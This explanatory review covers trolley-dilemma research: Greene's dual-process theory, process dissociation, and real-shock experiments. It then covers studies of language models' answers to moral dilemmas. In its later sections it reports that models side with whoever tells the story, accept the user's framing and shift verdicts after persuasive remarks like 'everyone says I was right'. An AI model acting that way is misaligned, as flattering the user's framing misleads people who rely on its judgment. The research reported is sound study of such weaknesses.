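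The most influential theory of how people answer sacrificial dilemmas is Greene's dual-process account. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) explain that, on this account, people who read the switch or the footbridge case do some simple cost-benefit reasoning, which favours saving the five. The footbridge case also provokes an emotional reaction against pushing a man to his death, and in most people this reaction outweighs the reasoning. In its usual form, the theory links slow, effortful reasoning with utilitarian answers and fast, automatic emotion with deontological ones.

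Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, trace the evidence back to a 2001 experiment in which Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case produced more activity in regions that researchers at the time linked to emotion, while "impersonal" ones such as the switch case produced more in regions linked to working memory. People also took unusually long to approve of personal harm, as though they first had to overcome a reaction against it.

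Other studies looked for the same conflict. In 2007, another team reported that six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, approved of sacrifices such as pushing the man more often than other people did. Greene proposed that the damage had weakened their emotional reaction. In 2008, Greene and colleagues asked people to watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers while they judged dilemmas. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts, although it did not make utilitarian answers less common.

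### Objections to the evidence

Quinlan and Cohen argue that all of this evidence is weak. The 2001 scans compared two kinds of story, so they couldn't show that people who approved of a sacrifice used different brain regions from people who rejected it. Many of the regions also have several functions. The ones Greene linked to emotion belong to a network that is also active when people's minds wander or when they hold details in memory, so activity there doesn't prove that somebody is reacting emotionally.

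The findings about response speed have not held up well either. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 response times and found that the slow approvals came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. The pattern disappeared when they excluded those dilemmas. Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then for a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and a deontological first answer changed to a utilitarian one in only 11%, so most people who ended with a utilitarian answer had started with one. Tinghög and colleagues studied more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often participants accepted the sacrifice.

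Quinlan and Cohen also object to the labels. To infer someone's reasoning from a choice, a researcher has to assume that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a sample would turn the trolley, that half may be utilitarians, or everyone may be guessing. As the vaccination dilemma showed, utilitarian reasoning can also lead to different choices. When five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas, they found that fewer than half involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

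Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. On this theory, people compare how much they value each group and choose the one they value more, with a bias towards or against acting. They do not have separate systems for reason and emotion. Reluctance to push the man would then be a bias towards inaction. This may describe the pattern of answers well, but calling the reluctance a bias does not by itself explain why people are more reluctant to push a man than to throw a switch, and emotion could still be the reason.

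Plunkett and Greene had defended the theory six years earlier by noting that people with certain brain injuries, frontotemporal dementia or psychopathy have weakened emotional responses and are more willing to accept sacrifices like the one on the footbridge. The psychologist Paul Conway, debating with the philosopher Guy Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, adds that the theory never matched each answer to one process. An answer reflects how strong a person's aversion to harm is relative to their thoughts about outcomes.

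Conway's version avoids the objection to the labels, but it is hard to test because almost any answer fits some balance between the two processes. Quinlan and Cohen ask defenders to name a result that would prove the theory wrong. Their argument is somewhat inconsistent, since they call the theory unfalsifiable while citing results that contradict its predictions about speed. Those predictions do look doubtful. The evidence from the patients better supports a more modest claim, that emotion helps explain why most people won't push the man. Neither side's evidence lets researchers tell from one answer how a person reached it.

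### Accepting a sacrifice without caring about the greater good

A separate objection is that sacrificial dilemmas may lack construct validity as a measure of utilitarian thinking. Utilitarianism requires people to give everyone's welfare equal weight, which may mean donating much of their income to strangers in distant countries. Somebody who would push the man has only shown that they are willing to override one rule against harm, and a complete egoist might do the same. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) therefore tested whether people who accept sacrifices are also more concerned about humanity in general.

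In one study, 194 Americans judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Those who accepted more sacrifices tended to score higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, such as not caring about people who fail in life (r = 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account (r = 0.25).

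In the second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who accepted more sacrifices offered slightly less (r = −0.12). When the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, they found no significant relationship.

These correlations don't mean that people who accept sacrifices are callous, since psychopathic traits accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the first study's answers. The lack of a correlation with donations is more important, because if the answers measured concern for the greater good, people who accepted sacrifices should have donated more. This finding is limited because the donations were also imaginary, and it may not apply to the switch case because all the dilemmas involved harming someone at close quarters.

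*Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), also by Kahane, adds that people's willingness to sacrifice someone depends on whether those involved are compatriots or foreigners, and relatives or strangers. A strict utilitarian would ignore these differences. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) therefore treats willingness to harm some people to help others as a separate dimension from impartial concern for everyone. For example, people who have donated a kidney to a stranger show unusually high empathy, while people who readily accept sacrificing others tend to show slightly less than average.

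### Process dissociation

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish between a respondent who cares a great deal about the five and one who cares little about the one. In 2013, Conway and Gawronski tried to separate the two with process dissociation, a method that adds dilemmas in which the harm does not serve the greater good. In a trolley version, pushing the man might only save an empty cart from damage. Concern for outcomes and respect for the rule against harm are then both reasons not to push him, but they conflict when pushing him would save five lives.

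The researcher calculates how often a person rejects each kind of harm. If R₁ is the rejection rate when the harm does not serve the greater good and R₂ is the rate when it does, then:

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ ÷ (1 − U)

U represents the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. The formulas come from a simple model in which concern for outcomes determines the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. A person therefore rejects beneficial harm with probability (1 − U) × D, and harm without a greater benefit with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives U.

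Suppose respondent A rejects 80% of the harms that don't serve the greater good and 50% of those that do. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D = 0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.71. The table compares A with two other invented respondents.

| Respondent | Rejects harm that doesn't serve the greater good | Rejects harm that does | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
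| C | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.38 |

B is more concerned about outcomes than A and also more averse to harm, but they get the same conventional score because both accept half of the ordinary sacrifices. C has the lowest U of the three because C also accepts half of the harms that bring no greater benefit, but would look the most utilitarian on the conventional score because C accepts 70% of the ordinary sacrifices.

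According to Conway, studies have found real groups that resemble B and C. People who consider it very important to be moral tend to score high on both measures. People with psychopathic traits have a much lower D than others and a somewhat lower U, which suggests that they accept sacrifices because the harm bothers them less, not because they care more about saving lives.

This supports Kahane's point about ordinary scores and offers a way to improve them. But Kahane replies in the same exchange that trolley stories cover only one implication of utilitarianism. Willingness to push somebody off a bridge tells us little about willingness to give up one's own income, and U is measured with the same kind of story. A high U therefore shows that someone responds to outcomes when deciding whether to harm people, which falls short of impartial concern for everyone.

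Quinlan and Cohen object that process dissociation doesn't account for mistakes. Suppose someone cares only about outcomes but picks the wrong answer 20% of the time. They reject 80% of the harms that don't serve the greater good and 20% of those that do, so U is 0.60 and D is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50. That D score indicates a substantial deontological inclination, though this person has none. Someone who answers at random also gets a D of 0.50, with a U of zero. Researchers who compare groups therefore need to check that one group wasn't just more careless.

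In most sacrificial dilemmas, following the rule against harm also means doing nothing, so people who dislike intervening can look deontological. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds stories in which somebody has to act to save the potential victim. Researchers can then separately estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Someone who won't push a man in front of a trolley and also won't pull him out of its way, whatever the consequences, may prefer not to act. The separation is disputable because reluctance to intervene may itself be a moral view, as Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to aid suggests. The model also keeps the assumption that people never make mistakes.

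### The mouse experiment

People's answers might predict what they would do even if researchers can't tell why they gave them. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, three psychologists at Ghent University, tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They first asked students to rate the options in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

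Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 other students who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it. The researchers point out that this seems to contradict the dual-process account, since real mice should provoke more emotion than imaginary ones and so produce more refusals.

Among the students who only read about the mice, those who had approved more of sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14). The association was weaker and not statistically significant for the students who actually faced the mice (odds ratio 1.35). In that group, however, students who had approved more of sacrifices reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive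 value for behaviour.

The data don't justify such a firm conclusion. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio among students who faced the mice, so there may have been no link, or one as strong as among the readers. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the study had too few participants for such a test and could not settle this point.

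The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately. Plunkett and Greene instead analysed the difference between the two ratings, to measure which option each student preferred. This difference predicted the real choices with an odds ratio of 1.56, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction discards information, because a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as one who strongly disapproves of both. This is true, but the students had to choose between the options, so their relative preference seems natural to measure. A weak link remains possible under either analysis.

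Plunkett and Greene also think that the experiment sets too high a standard for trolley dilemmas. They compare the dilemmas to visual illusions, which can reveal how everybody's vision works without showing who has the best eyesight. The contrast between people's answers to the switch and footbridge cases can likewise reveal something about moral thinking even if it doesn't predict who will press a button. In *What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that people rarely face such decisions but often judge others who do. Bostyn and Roets agree that the dilemmas have these uses, but want researchers to study differences between people as well.

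### Belief, judgment and action

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) doubt that the students believed in the shocks. Many students have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake. Bostyn and Roets reply that they measured disbelief and that removing the most sceptical students did not change the results. However, the average student reported being 55% sure that no shock would come. These doubts don't change which option would hurt fewer mice, but they make the decision less serious, so the experiment was probably only partly real to many participants.

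Colman and colleagues also point out that participants in most trolley research judge whether an action is morally acceptable, while students in the mouse experiment were never asked whether pressing the button was right. The experiment therefore can't show a gap between moral judgment and behaviour, because a person can consider an action wrong and still do it.

In an earlier experiment by Gold, Colman and Pulford, the difference between stated and real choices went in the opposite direction. Participants could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal.

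| Experiment | Said they would intervene | Really intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a meal differs from inflicting pain, especially when the meal would not have existed without the experiment and the child is on another continent. They may be right, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The table is discouraging for anyone who wants to use surveys to predict behaviour, because the errors go in both directions. A researcher could adjust for them if people always understated their willingness to intervene.

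A separate 2015 study of the children's meals by Colman and colleagues included a footbridge version, in which participants could save five meals by dragging the single child's photo into the path of the threat. As in ordinary trolley studies, fewer people considered this permissible than clicking a switch, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people did each. The best-known result in trolley research may therefore describe judgments better than actions, although the study could have missed a real difference in behaviour.

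### Real shocks to people

Bostyn and a larger team later replaced the mice with human volunteers who worked with the experimenters and received real shocks. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results. A later version of the preprint, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants in two studies.

In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes an experiment in which participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later. Three people sat there with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could let this happen or go over to the third person, make eye contact and redirect the shock by pressing a button on that person's shoulder. The participant then watched the shock and faced the same choice again.

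This time, the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The link was moderate according to the preprint, but "very modest" according to Bostyn. The researchers also varied how close the participant was to the potential victims and whether the victims were men or women, but neither significantly affected the choices.

About a third of participants changed their decision in the second round, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Redirecting the shock both times gives one person two shocks, while redirecting it only the first time results in three shocks, one for each person. A researcher who saw only the first round would label both groups as utilitarian, although those who switched may have cared about fairness from the start. Switching doesn't prove that they did, because a utilitarian would also spread the pain if they thought a second shock would hurt the same person more than twice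 as much as the first.

Bostyn reports that people's first decision did not predict their second, even though two-thirds of them repeated their choice. Chance alone could produce that much repetition. If 80% redirected the shock in each round and their two decisions were unrelated, 68% would choose the same option twice. Even a person's real behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what they will do next, after someone has been hurt.

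Some participants explained their decisions by talking about reducing the total harm or refusing to hurt anyone. Others gave reasons that fit neither principle. One thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be alone. Another said that fate had decided who sat where, and that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

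There are several possible reasons why the hypothetical answers predicted behaviour in this experiment but not in the one with mice:

- The human experiment had more participants, so it could detect a weaker link. The two results may not even conflict, since the mouse data are compatible with a modest link.
- Only about 30 students refused to redirect the shock to the single mouse. When nearly everyone does the same thing, there is little variation to predict.
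- The hypothetical dilemmas were mostly about harming people, so they resembled the human experiment more closely.
- Real shocks to people in the same room may have been easier to believe in, especially after the participant had watched the first one.

The researchers did not vary these features one at a time. Repeating the human procedure with mice, for instance, would help show whether the kind of victim matters.

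### Familiar settings and real stakes

Moving a dilemma closer to everyday life can change people's judgments. In an online study reported in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) had 1,215 people read either about a runaway train or about a game show in which five contestants would lose their winnings unless somebody made one other contestant lose instead. Readers found the game show more believable. In the train story, more people thought that a passenger should intervene than thought a bystander should, but when the game show was worth £200,000 to each contestant, more thought that an audience member should intervene than thought a fellow contestant should.

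The researchers then held a real quiz with £10 prizes. Observers' judgments again resembled those about the train, with 67% thinking that a player should save the five but only 47% thinking that an audience member should. At least on this point, the familiar story therefore predicted judgments about the real quiz less well than the outlandish one did. The evidence is weak, because there were only 91 observers and the difference was barely significant.

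The quiz also showed that asking people only whether an action is right can give a misleading forecast of what they do. About 78% of the people who could intervene did so, whether they were players or audience members. Yet participants' average rating of the action was slightly on the "wrong" side of the scale. Gold and colleagues suggest that some people acted against their own judgment, or that they considered more than right and wrong.

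The gap between hypothetical answers and real behaviour can be much larger when people have something to gain. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to spare another person electric shocks. Whatever they kept could grow to as much as £200. On average they kept £12.52, while 26 people who only imagined the situation expected to keep £1.53. The format may explain part of the difference, because the first group made 20 separate decisions and the second answered one short question. In a second study, hypothetical answers moved closer to real behaviour as people received more detail about the situation.

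### Claims that an answer can support

Dilemma answers are most useful for showing which features of a story influence people's judgments. This use doesn't require anyone in the sample to be a consistent utilitarian or to act as they say they would, so the results of the mouse experiment and the quiz don't undermine it.

A hypothetical answer predicts an individual's behaviour only weakly at best. Predicting behaviour requires a separate test in a setting like the one of interest. For example, participants' percentages in the vaccination experiment don't estimate how many doses real volunteers would set aside. A real volunteer would see the people in the queue and might worry about angering them. The next day, the volunteer might also favour those who had missed out, as participants did after the first shock.

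Inferring a moral theory from one answer is the least reliable of these uses, and researchers face the same problem when they call a language model utilitarian. Asking people for their reasons helps, although they may not know or admit them. A researcher could also borrow from process dissociation by adding a vaccination story in which the celebrities have almost no followers. A participant who would delay health workers for popular celebrities but not for obscure ones is responding to the public benefit. One who would delay them in both cases may not mind breaking the schedule, may want to obey the official who called, or may not have read the story carefully.

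## Putting dilemmas to language models

Researchers can put the same dilemma to a language model a thousand times in an afternoon, and the model starts each new conversation with no record of its earlier answers. This makes experiments quick and cheap, but researchers can easily mistake an effect of the wording for a moral view. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* describes an early example. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it in several ways whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

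### The procedure

A language model usually picks each token, a small piece of text, partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers have to measure how often each answer occurs and whether morally irrelevant details change that rate. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of stability the test of moral sensitivity. A sensitive model should identify much the same moral features in two prompts that describe the same moral situation.

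A careful experiment has six steps:

1. Fix the model version. A general name such as "gpt-4o" can later point to a different version, so use a dated one, and record the settings.
2. Write several prompts that pose the same dilemma. At least one should describe the case in full, because the name of a famous dilemma may trigger a memorised answer.
3. Vary the order of the options and the point of view from which the story is told.
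4. Put each prompt to the model many times, in separate conversations. With 100 answers per prompt, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.
5. Classify refusals and evasive answers separately from yes and no.
6. Repeat the experiment on another day.

Repeated answers from one model are easy to misinterpret. Asking 1,000 randomly chosen people whether they would pull the lever lets a researcher estimate what the population thinks, but asking a model 1,000 times shows only how one system responds to one prompt. It is more like asking one person 1,000 times and erasing their memory after each answer. If the model chooses the lever 300 times, the margin of error is about 3 points, but that covers only the randomness in picking tokens. Collecting more answers doesn't show what would happen with another prompt, model or date. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral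 Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas but treated the dilemmas as the sample, which left at most 18 data points for each comparison.

Asking a model to play many different people doesn't make its answers a substitute for a survey of real people either. The title of *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) states its main finding. The researchers had models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, answer survey questions as 200 different personas in each condition.

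### Do smarter models become more utilitarian?

In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. In their prompt, they named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. They sent this prompt to each model 1,000 times, then did the same with the footbridge case.

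GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever in 41.5% of its responses and o1-mini in 99.2%. In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man, while o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its responses. Pfeffer and colleagues counted evasive answers and refusals separately. They concluded that ChatGPT's answers were becoming "decisively more utilitarian" as its abilities grew.

The original experiment used only one wording for each case. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated it with the same version of GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, but not o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. Himmelreich collected 1,000 answers per model to each original prompt on 5 March 2026, and 100 answers to each of several other versions on 14 March. One version reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the case in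 full, and a third asked whether the act was "morally permissible".

The table shows the percentage of yes answers on 14 March. Figures in brackets show refusals and evasive answers where these totalled more than 5%.

| Case and model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
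| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

In the lever case, GPT-4o went from choosing the lever 14% of the time to almost 100% when the prompt described the case or asked about permissibility. With those prompts, all four models nearly always chose the lever, so the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. Himmelreich also points out that GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, said yes every time even to the original prompt. This is weak evidence, as Himmelreich partly concedes in a footnote. GPT-4o-mini may simply tend to say yes, since it still did so 91% of the time in a version where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. In that version,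 o3-mini and o3 never said yes.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low figure to safety refusals, which a request for personal advice seems to trigger. Refusals are clearly part of the explanation, since only 31 of the 100 answers to the original prompt were a plain yes or no. But 17 of those 31 were no, and when another version of the prompt used "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o almost never avoided the question and still answered no 59% of the time. A request for advice also can't explain the refusals by itself, because the full description included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o answered it every time.

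The footbridge results partly support the original claim. When the prompt described the case, 71% of o3-mini's answers and 43% of o3's were yes, while none of GPT-4o's or GPT-4o-mini's were. With the original prompt, however, most answers from both reasoning models were refusals or no. GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure in the footbridge case, with 92% of its answers calling it permissible to push the man, but only 7% said that the user should push him. These answers don't have to conflict, because an act can be permissible without being what somebody should do. The permissibility question is therefore not fully equivalent to the original, and the full description is a better check.

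### Refusals and changes over time

How researchers count refusals can determine the result. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, treats a refusal as choosing the outcome of inaction, on the grounds that inaction has foreseeable consequences. Under that rule, GPT-4o would be counted as letting the five die in 86% of its answers to the original prompt. The rule is reasonable for a machine that controls the lever, since refusing to answer has the same effect as deciding not to pull it, but it is misleading for a chatbot that gives advice, because it records a refusal to advise as a moral judgment.

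It can also be hard to say what counts as a refusal. Of GPT-4o's 1,000 answers in the lever case on 5 March, 436 were refusals under a strict rule, but only 137 were under Himmelreich's main rule, which followed that of Pfeffer and colleagues. The main rule excluded the other 299 because they began by declining but then discussed the dilemma. Some refusals had little to do with ethics. In the original study, o1-mini treated the footbridge case as a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental health services.

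GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On 5 March, 30% of its answers to the original lever prompt were yes. Nine days later, only 14% were, with the same prompt and model version. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the rate had been almost constant throughout the first session. Most of the drop came from there being fewer clear answers, whose share fell from 51% to 31%. The share of yes among clear answers also fell, from 59% to 45%, but that could be chance because the second session had only 31 clear answers. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

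OpenAI's responses include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind each answer and might have revealed such a change. Himmelreich did not record it and advises other researchers to do so. Himmelreich also recommends using several prompts, testing on several dates, analysing refusals instead of discarding them, and keeping safety behaviour separate from moral reasoning. A further recommendation is that researchers register their plans in advance, so that they can't try many prompts and report the one that gave the result they wanted. Himmelreich had not registered this study, which covered only OpenAI models and yes-or-no questions. Himmelreich adds that even a stable yes may not reflect a utilitarian commitment, for the reasons Kahane gave about people.

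### Which changes matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared how different changes to a dilemma's text and to the instructions affect models' verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and had a separate model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller set of posts.

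| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs not all identical) | 8.3% |
| Minor edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| New point of view or style | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model | 22.5% |
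| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Minor edits therefore made no more difference than asking the same question again. Retelling the story had a much larger effect, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all kept the central conflict. The researchers mostly attribute this effect to point of view, but one of the two retellings stayed in the first person and mainly removed the forum's language. It still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so style may matter more than who tells the story.

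With no instructions, the models often gave supportive advice without blaming anyone, and the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Part of the 55% may arise because free-form advice is hard to classify. Two people who sorted a sample of these answers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame.

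Verdicts changed most often in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of comparisons, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the final question was replaced with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

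Irrelevant material can also affect how a model answers the same dilemma. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They placed the texts before moral questions from three benchmarks and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

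In ambiguous scenarios, the texts shifted the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and type of text. In easy scenarios, where one option was clearly better, the largest shift was in Llama. Unpleasant texts lowered its probability of choosing the better option by almost 30 points compared with no text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points across the models, so much of Llama's drop probably came from adding any text at all. Emotional content clearly mattered on another benchmark, where unpleasant texts made Gemma 53 points more likely than neutral ones to call everyday behaviour wrong.

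Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did turning on reasoning in Qwen. Effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, and Shaw and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models.

### Tests of newer models

Huang's experiment covered ten more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers. Let p₊ be the probability that it favours the option with the greater total benefit when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then:

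stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, the stance is 0.2 and the pull is 0.6. The model's answers lean slightly towards the option, with a strong bias towards "yes". A researcher who asked only the first question would report 90% support for the option.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91, so it nearly always said no, whichever question Huang asked. Most of this pull came from the word itself and the rest from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08, but it leaned strongly towards the label that meant yes (+0.42) when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. Reversing the question would not have revealed this. Reasoning reduced the lean to 0.22, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible. Newer models were not consistently less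 biased than older ones.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, and other models then classified the answers. At least 97% of the answers contained a clear decision, and two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. The decisions also closely matched the models' ratings of the same actions (median r = 0.87). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results changed most when they removed the answer format, but they also removed the request for a verdict, whereas Huang still asked for a decision. It is probably safest to ask for a decision and let the model word it.

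In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 which of two moral violations, such as a betrayal and a physical injury, was worse. If a model picks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it must also pick A as worse than C, or no ranking can describe its choices. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, even by a lenient standard. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

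After the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set of answers. Averaging over both orders is still a good way to cancel a preference for the first option, but the result describes a tendency across many conversations and may not match what a user sees in one conversation, with the options in one order. The researchers read each choice from the model's first token, before any reasoning, so the models might be more consistent if they could reason before answering.

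### Consistency without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can be trained to be consistent without any improvement in its moral judgment. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. They expected that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

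| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and its choices depended less on the order of the options, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at understanding fables. This is partly because the reward favoured arguments that the model found convincing, and nothing in the training checked whether their premises were true or complete. The model learned to write "must" and "should" more often. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

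Swapping the options tests only whether their order affects the choice. A model that always picked the option with the longer description would pass, even though moral considerations played no part in its choices. To test whether a model's choice depends on a factor that matters, a researcher also has to change that factor and see whether the answer changes, for example by comparing popular with obscure celebrities in the vaccination story.

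Putting four worked examples in the prompt cut the untrained model's order effects to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. The study covered one small model, trained once in each of three ways. All three training runs made the model more consistent when the order changed, without making it less likely to side with the user telling the story.

### Looking for a way out

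The dilemmas so far have mostly offered two options, but a good adviser would look for a third. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas were adapted from film plots, and the rest involved decisions an AI system might face. One added option was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the story had overlooked. Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each dilemma.

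People and most models chose the compromise more often than any other option. But the models' choices depended heavily on who had written the alternatives:

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The percentages combine compromises and reframings. Models may prefer GPT-5's writing style, regardless of what it proposes. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which could also explain the gap, although people's choices hardly differed between the two sets. A researcher could settle this by having people and GPT-5 write alternatives for the same dilemmas, then rewriting all the alternatives in one style.

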